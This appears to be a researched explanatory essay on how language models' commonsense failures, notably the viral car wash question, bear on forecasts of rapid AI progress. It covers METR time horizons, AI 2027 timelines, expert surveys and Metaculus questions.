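# Forecasts of rapid AI progress and language models' failures on commonsense questions

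## The forecasts, the failures and why they seem to conflict

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research within a few years. Those systems run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which still get some questions wrong that most people find easy. The best-known example spread across social media in February 2026. A user of the social network Mastodon had told ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked each whether to walk there or drive. All four answered that he should walk (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*).

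The right answer is to drive, because a car wash can only clean a car that is there. The question doesn't state this, but people infer it from the purpose of the trip. Someone going to the same car wash to buy a gift card should walk instead. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the gift-card contrast, describes the question as a conflict between a salient cue (the short distance) and a hidden constraint, meaning an unstated condition that decides the right answer.

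The explanations given for the wrong answers are nearly all about distance. In *I want to wash my car*, a poll of language models by the AI company Opper, Llama 3.3 70B gave the short distance as its reason for walking and added that walking is healthier and avoids the trouble of parking. When Opper moved the car wash to 8,500 meters, 44 of 46 votes went to driving, but even then the stated reason was the length of the walk, not the need to bring the car. Jo sorted the failed answers of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that about a tenth mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these answers said, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive." *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) uses the term *salience bias* for this tendency to give the stated number more weight than the unstated need. The term describes the answers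 but doesn't identify their cause, since a model's explanation is output from the same process and may not match what produced the choice.

A single screenshot is weak evidence for or against a model's common sense. In Taiwan, *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026) reported on February 13 that when an online personality asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away, ChatGPT answered "walk" and Google's Gemini answered "drive". Other ChatGPT users said that theirs had correctly answered "drive", and *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* prints a Gemini answer that recommends walking.

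### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 people were arguing about a much stronger system, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

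Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He granted that the model looked like a genuine advance, but wrote that success on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests, does not prove AGI. "I suspect we will see loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks," he added, and he called the whole assessment very tentative.

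AGI usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most mental work, though the people arguing over Astra had no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* quotes that phrase and reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier. Brockman himself described it to reporters as a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

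Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further than Brockman and wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* dates the post to September 6. Huang gave no definition, and Marcus replied that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. In March Huang had used a modest definition, an AI that creates a billion-dollar company. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that a briefly viral app would have satisfied him, while he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

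Marcus prefers a different standard. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, cites a common definition of AGI as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into ten concrete tests, which include laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. By Marcus's count, Astra meets one or two of the ten. The tests are harder than the definition suggests, because one requires writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do. Neither Huang nor Marcus is a neutral judge, since Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and Marcus has a bet with Brundage on the ten tasks.

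Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also told Roytburg that AGI had not arrived. He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. One task with an older model is weak evidence about Astra, though Marcus expects this sort of trouble.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

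A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of writing and gradually adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Those predictions therefore reflect what people write down. People often write that a short trip is better on foot, but they have little reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. This is a plausible explanation of the car wash error, but not an established one. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay similarly says that a model can make such mistakes when it has not seen a question of this kind before.

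A second stage of training uses rewards. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes people score the answers by comparing them. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking the final number or running the code against tests, which makes it practical to train on vast numbers of attempts. Everyday advice can't be checked this way. This may be part of why a model can get very good at programming while remaining unreliable about errands, and Marcus expects Astra too to do best in "verifiable domains". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a research survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), notes that human scoring can strengthen biases that the raters share.

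Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps affect the answer because each new token depends on all the text before it. Once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" becomes the likely continuation. Jo produced a similar effect with instructions alone. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write down the situation and the task first raised its correct answers from 0 to 17 out of 20. This result covers one question and one model, and a prompt that dictates the steps differs from a mode in which the model generates its own. Still, it is consistent with Hay's remark to IBM that the failing models were typically small or had "thinking" switched off.

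So the setting a tester used matters a good deal. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the choice of prompt, setting and tools to bring out a model's abilities. A failure in a quick mode shows what users of that mode will get, but it is weaker evidence about the best the model can do.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark at the center of the argument over Astra, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that feeds a model its inputs and manages its memory) that suited OpenAI's system, and 62.7% with the neutral harness that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses to compare models. Both scores are real, but according to Diario TI they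 measure different things, because the first harness let the model keep internal state between steps and the second holds conditions equal.

ARC Prize did not treat either score as proof of general intelligence. "We are not claiming that it is AGI," its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The foundation also pointed out that its puzzles, unlike everyday life, are closed and deterministic. Live Science also reports a complaint from two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, about "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different prompts or settings until it produces a peak score. Such a score reflects a model's best result, while someone who types one question into a chatbot gets something closer to the average.

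A researcher who says that a model fails where people succeed needs a human baseline, the score that people get on the same questions under stated conditions. The conditions can change this score a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline is based on the number of actions people take, and Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed with the adapted harness. Li and colleagues had five people judge each of their everyday scenarios and kept only those on which at least four agreed. They warn that the human score on the remaining scenarios is therefore optimistic, because the same people's judgments determined both the score and which scenarios were kept.

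The remaining problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can repeat an answer that it could not have worked out. Song and colleagues describe keeping questions private or continually replacing them as defenses against models that fit public tests too closely. Researchers can also change details that should not matter, such as names or the order of the options, and see whether the score drops. Contamination is now a serious problem for the car wash question, which drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News alone. A developer also published a repository for testing models on it. If a model was trained on web text from after February 2026, its training data probably includes both the question and the explanation. If that model now answers "drive", that shows little about how it would handle similar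 questions written after its training.

### What counts as a commonsense failure

A commonsense question is about everyday objects, people or events, and most adults can answer it without special knowledge. A commonsense failure is a wrong answer to such a question. Some defenders of the models object that the car wash question is unclear, and IBM quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The objection has some force in general, because a question that people disagree on cannot show that a model lacks common sense. Agreement among people is a reasonable test of whether the objection applies, and Li and colleagues adopted their four-in-five rule for this purpose. It would not help much if models asked for clarification each time, which Hay thinks would annoy users very quickly.

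Several other well-known errors look similar but have different causes. Song and colleagues trace counting errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, partly to tokenization, because the model receives chunks of text rather than separate letters. False statements of fact, or hallucinations, are another kind of error. A made-up court case is a failure of knowledge, and a person with excellent common sense might not spot it. OpenAI measures hallucinations separately, and Live Science reports that the rate on internal tests fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. Failures on hard puzzles are also different, because many people fail them too. The survey mentions experiments in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed as a stacking puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, got longer, and a published criticism that the design of those experiments was unfair to the models.

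The survey, which appeared in February 2026, sorts failures in two ways, one of which is by the kind of reasoning involved. It separates embodied reasoning, which depends on the physical world, from non-embodied reasoning, which it divides into informal and formal.

| Kind of reasoning | What it covers | Examples of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Informal (non-embodied) | Intuitive judgment in everyday and social life | Keeping to a learned pattern after the context has changed; misjudging what another person believes |
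| Formal (non-embodied) | Explicit rules in logic, mathematics and code | Learning that A is B without inferring that B is A; errors in counting and long multiplication |
| Embodied | Space, objects and physical laws, whether in text, images or real environments | Wrong sizes, weights or positions; missing what an object is good for |

The other division is by type of failure. A *fundamental* failure comes from the way developers build and train language models and shows up across many tasks. An *application-specific limitation* is a weakness in one domain where people expect competence, such as judging what others know. A *robustness* failure occurs when a model that scores well gets a question wrong after someone changes its wording or order without changing its logic.

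The car wash question involves two of the kinds of reasoning. Knowing that the car has to be there is physical common sense, which Song and colleagues place under embodied reasoning even when the test consists only of text. Being swayed by the short distance resembles what they describe under informal reasoning as weak inhibitory control, in which a default response persists when the situation calls for another. They class both failures as fundamental, which implies that better versions of the same kind of model will keep them. The evidence does not justify that label. Much of the research they review used models from 2025 or earlier, and they report that GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, while later models such as o1-mini solve many of them. They add that small changes to the tests still cause errors in the newer models. Both observations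 rest on outputs, which alone cannot show whether a flaw comes from the design or is limited to one generation of models.

### Two questions inside the dispute

People who cite the car wash question against the forecasts claim both that the failures show a gap that more training and computing power will not close, and that such a gap would delay what the forecasts predict. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Brockman came close to doing so earlier in 2026, when he said that AGI would arrive within a couple of years "in a way that is still going to be jagged", according to R&D World, meaning that it would be strong at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. He expected the weakest performance to rise far enough to cover almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Marcus accepts both claims. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he described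 language models as "deeply flawed imitators" and argued that the gains from scale were already fading.

The first claim can be checked fairly directly by giving newer models fresh questions of the same kind and comparing their answers with people's. The second depends on what is being forecast. If the forecast is that AI will match a well-educated adult across the board, that includes everyday judgment, so each such failure counts against it. These failures are weaker evidence against a forecast that AI research will be automated. Programming errors often show up when the code runs, and a system that tells people to walk to the car wash might still write and test software well. Evidence that research has its own hidden constraints, and that models miss those too, would count against that forecast. For example, a model might not notice that an experiment runs without an error but measures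 the wrong thing.

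## How forecasts are made and where common sense enters them

The most cited forecasts of rapid progress extend a trend measured mostly in software work. Surveys of experts ask about AGI under much broader definitions. The best-known AGI question on the forecasting platform Metaculus includes an old test of common sense.

### Extending the trend in task length

Many forecasts of short timelines rely on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR expects a model with a 50% horizon of two hours to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

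To get the number, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*. In symbols:

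p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

A wrong answer about a car wash doesn't change this number, because the suite has no questions of that kind. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. METR wants the tasks to be fair to both people and models, so the task writers try to state whatever decides the right answer. This removes much of what makes the car wash question hard. Common sense can still matter inside a long task. If a model overlooks what a piece of software is for and fails the final check as a result, that failure lowers its success rate.

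The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore fail the same question on every attempt, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the car wash question in Jo's baseline runs, while its average still rises.

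### The latest horizons and how fast they double

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The frontier time horizon was then at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3.1 hours at 80%. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test suite had too few tasks hard enough to show where the strongest models fail.

METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week,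 and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

The estimated doubling time depends on which models and years the analyst includes. METR's original estimate was seven months for the period since 2019, with a possible speed-up to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and got a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered some recent values. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* describes the same update as growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure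 doesn't yet show that slowdown.

Forecasters convert these rates into dates with simple arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will handle a task that takes a person a work-year, about 2,000 hours. A horizon of 16 hours has to grow 125-fold to reach that length, or just under seven doublings, and a horizon of 3.1 hours has to grow 645-fold, or a little over nine doublings.

| Starting horizon | Success rate | Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
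|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 4 months | 28 months |
| 3.1 hours | 80% | 4 months | 37 months |
| 16 hours | 50% | 7 months | 49 months |
| 3.1 hours | 80% | 7 months | 65 months |

If both horizons double every four months, the stricter success rate adds a little over nine months to the wait. A doubling time of seven months rather than four adds 21 months, even at a 50% success rate. If the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours, roughly the work week reported in November, and doubles every 3.6 months, the wait is about 20 months.

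Many uses need more than 80% reliability. A rough extrapolation from the 50% horizon of 16 hours and the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, some 31 months behind the 50% horizon, if the logistic curve holds at higher reliability levels. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

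The gap between the 50% and 90% horizons may also widen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon will be years to decades on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, while the 90% horizon on the same tasks will be more like hours or days. Going from one working day to one work-year takes about eight doublings, or 32 months if the horizon doubles every four months, so in that case a delay of nine months would be far too short.

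The starting values are uncertain too. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, it takes 15 months to go from the low end of that interval to the high end. Part of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times used for comparison. METR had measured these for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the others.

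ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that is only about five months of progress. The doubling time itself could be biased if more skilled professionals did METR's harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

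### Objections to the success rate and the tasks

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the graph's premise flawed. He objects to rating each problem by how long an expert takes and then rating a model by the length of problem it gets right half the time. He also quotes a social media prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. He thinks the prediction fails the "circle the r's in Strawberry" sniff test.

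The car wash question supports Marcus's point about human time. People can answer it in a few seconds, so if human time measured difficulty in general, strong models should almost never miss it. METR's claim in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) is narrower. It found that the time experts need strongly predicts models' success on its software and reasoning tasks, and it also wrote that models could not reliably handle even low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Marcus's example is good evidence against treating the time horizon as a measure of general ability, but it doesn't show that the software trend is wrong.

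On the success rate, METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. This supports the estimated growth rate, but a system that fails half the time still isn't useful to an employer, so anyone forecasting dependable work has to add the months calculated above.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He also objects to the tasks themselves, drawing on METR's own list of ways they differ from real ones. A program scores the results, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The last difference matters for common sense, because a wrong assumption about the purpose of a job can do serious harm when nobody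 gets a second try.

METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked beyond software to areas including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth at very different levels. If horizons double every four months, one that is ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, behind. If everyday judgment starts lower but improves as fast as software skill, the errors imply a delay of this kind. If it improves more slowly, the gap widens, and the software trend gives dates that are too early for any work that depends on everyday judgment.

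Ramez Naam thinks the gap is widening in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the length of task agents can complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027, a scenario discussed below, would predict. At a lower success rate, the trend is clearly upward. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

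### From task length to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI companies automate their own research and progress speeds up sharply during 2027. The first major milestone in the group's current model is an automated coder, an AI system so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

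The group's model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods. The forecasters estimate how much of it an automated coder would need and when a company will have that much. They first based the estimate on METR's horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) called this method serviceable but listed "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upward.

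The August update added two other methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect a company with an automated coder to have. The other, which they weight most heavily, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

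Kokotajlo's median estimates put the present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. This date depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and starting from there moves the date to the spring of 2030.

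The doubling time also has weak support. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. The AI Futures Project says that employees probably overestimate the benefit, though it adds that a constant bias would matter less than a growing one. Kokotajlo uses a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

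Coding uplift accounts for the gap between benchmarks and real work better than horizons do. When a model misunderstands what a program is for and an engineer has to repair the result, the lost time reduces the uplift. The starting value therefore already reflects current failures of common sense, to the extent that they affect coding. It is harder to tell whether these failures will delay the last part of the work.

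The full model assumes that AI can do every coding task once it reaches some finite level of ability, which Marcus would probably reject. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling lies above 100%, so the curve passes 100% instead of only approaching it. The forecasters chose this because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some important tasks that people do better, which they consider unrealistic. Anyone who thinks that the car wash error reflects a permanent gap, and that the gap affects coding, would dispute this choice. A separate parameter allows for a long tail of difficult tasks, so persistent errors can delay the date in this model, but not indefinitely.

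Halstead raises a related worry, that "epistemics and alignment" may become the bottleneck. By this he means roughly whether a system forms sound beliefs and does what people intend. If these abilities improve slowly and technical skill can't make up for them, uplift could stop following its trend. Partly because of such unknowns, he lowers the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland also moves his dates later, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

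All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for more confidence, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have been biased toward their existing views. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project about his differences with Kokotajlo, attributes much of their disagreement outside the model's parameters to a "pure vibes-level difference". The forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the milestone without proving them wrong.

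### The November revision

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

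The revision is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One important input was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Models' everyday judgment could lag behind such an index without much effect on their scores.

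Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

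This milestone also leaves more room for commonsense failures than coding does, because a researcher has to decide what is worth testing. In METR's November update, staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also graded *AI 2027* against events. It concluded that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures and how the graders combined them. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculated that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The scenario did well on the automation of coding in early 2026. It did worse on China, where it predicted that the government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and on how prominent AI would be in public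 opinion.

The authors graded their own predictions and removed some older ones from the count, including those on benchmarks in mid-2025. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario, which makes the comparison of speeds harder to interpret. By November they believed the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That figure covers one quantity at one company, so it doesn't overturn the August grade. Still, *AI 2027* has held up better than one would expect if progress had stalled soon after its publication. The benchmark and software trends since October 2025 don't support Marcus's claim of fading gains, though they can't show whether everyday judgment has kept up.

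More cautious forecasters have instead underestimated progress. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. Neither underestimate shows that experts are wrong about work outside the benchmarks.

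### Surveys and their definitions of AGI

The institute's own survey gives much later dates for AGI. It questioned its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts thought about 80% likely. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

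The definition explains much of the gap from the AI Futures dates. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That includes executive assistants and travel agents, whose work is full of unstated constraints. A system that planned a trip by distance and overlooked the client's reason for going would fail in those jobs, however well it programmed. Because failure in one such occupation is enough to delay AGI under this definition, commonsense failures are direct evidence about the date. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

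Wording alone can move a survey's results by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and used two definitions. *High-level machine intelligence* meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* meant that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The median date was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations.

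An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents didn't work out what the definitions implied. A change of wording can shift such a median far more than a viral failure does, so it would be a mistake to read much into how the median moves after one. The survey also predates reasoning modes and every model discussed in this section.

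### The commonsense test on Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone can submit a probability or a date, and the site combines the answers. In late July 2026 its median date for the first "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. The question doesn't depend on anyone's impression of whether a system is intelligent. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize's silver award, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person;
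- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with little practice on past papers;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of its first level in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The Winograd condition is a commonsense test. In a typical item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. Language models solved the original version years ago. The 90% threshold also allows one error in ten, so a model could meet the condition and still make mistakes such as telling people to walk to the car wash. This part of the question is unlikely to determine the date.

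A recent failure could matter more for the Turing test. A judge can ask about a car wash, although a person might also slip on a trick question, and the machine only has to be hard to tell from people. Such a failure could matter even more for a second Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", whose median in July was October 2032. It requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges deliberately look for questions that people handle better than machines. They could write new questions with hidden constraints, and a system that kept getting them wrong would have trouble passing.

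## Four readings of a simple failure and what each predicts

People who agree that a model got the car wash question wrong can still draw opposite conclusions about the forecasts, because they explain the error differently. The model may lack an ability that more of the current training won't supply. It may have the ability in a weak form that improves with each release. Its developers may have trained it intensively on programming and hardly at all on errands. Or it may be able to work out the answer but fail with that wording or in that setting. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model.

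### A missing ability

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) argues that LLMs are missing something, citing easy tasks that models of the time got wrong. His longest example is a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. He asked for the smallest number of moves that would turn one arrangement into another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, wrote that it had double-checked its solution several times, but the solution had pieces making illegal moves and vanishing from the board. GPT-4.5 shuffled the pieces until they fit and gave 30 moves as the minimum. The right answer is 15. A commenter pointed out that a 15-move solution can be shown to be the shortest without a search, because each move takes one piece one square and the six pieces have to travel 2, 3, 3, 2,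 2 and 3 squares, which adds up to 15.

Other examples are closer to the car wash. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, but later in the scene she touched the object in her pocket. When he asked Claude to write the inner life of a two- or three-year-old, it wrote an older child. In a new chat, Claude estimated that the character was between four and seven. Models he had told to ask exactly one question at a time kept asking several.

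Sotala argues that the models' broad training surely included many puzzles, stories and instructions of this sort, so these tasks should be easy for them given everything else they can do. He infers from their failures that the training didn't carry over even to simple tasks that differ a little from the familiar ones. A general intelligence has to cope with situations that nobody prepared it for, which is harder still. He expects language models to need at least a few more breakthroughs to become AGI, but he doesn't claim that they never can.

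Sotala explains the failure with an idea from another forum writer, Thane Ruthenis. In this view, a model finds the stored "template" that best matches the problem and fills in the details, whereas a person can build a new picture of the situation and correct it until it fits. The car wash question would match a very common template about covering short distances, which includes the advice to walk. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current AI progress models*, a post from October 2025, calls the same tendency "sleepwalking" and cites Sotala's examples. The idea describes the answers well, but Sotala presents it as an intuition from long use of the models and admits he has no rigorous argument for it.

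If he is right, most forecasts of AGI within five years are too early, because they assume present methods are enough. He considers Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* the most plausible near-term forecast. Ruthenis expects continued progress but no AGI from any known method. A bolder forecast, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025. Its author complains that models in everyday use make errors such as treating an event in 2025 as the cause of one in 2024, and argues that AGI depends on deep scientific discoveries that could easily take many decades.

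That post's first reason, low scores on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, has held up poorly. A Google model has since passed 85% on the original ARC-AGI, and GPT-6 Astra did well on the newer ARC-AGI-3. The author had called these tests a low bar and wrote that even a perfect score wouldn't show AGI, so the new scores weaken the post's claim that progress is slow more than its claim about missing discoveries.

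Some of Sotala's examples also look less serious when compared with a fair human baseline. One commenter tried the sliding puzzle as a model has to, in text alone, without drawing or copying. They repeatedly lost track of the pieces, confused the current board with the target, and reached 15 moves with about 80% confidence. Other commenters pointed out that students rarely apply what they have learned to a problem that looks different. The jacket error is harder to excuse this way because the writer has only one object to track.

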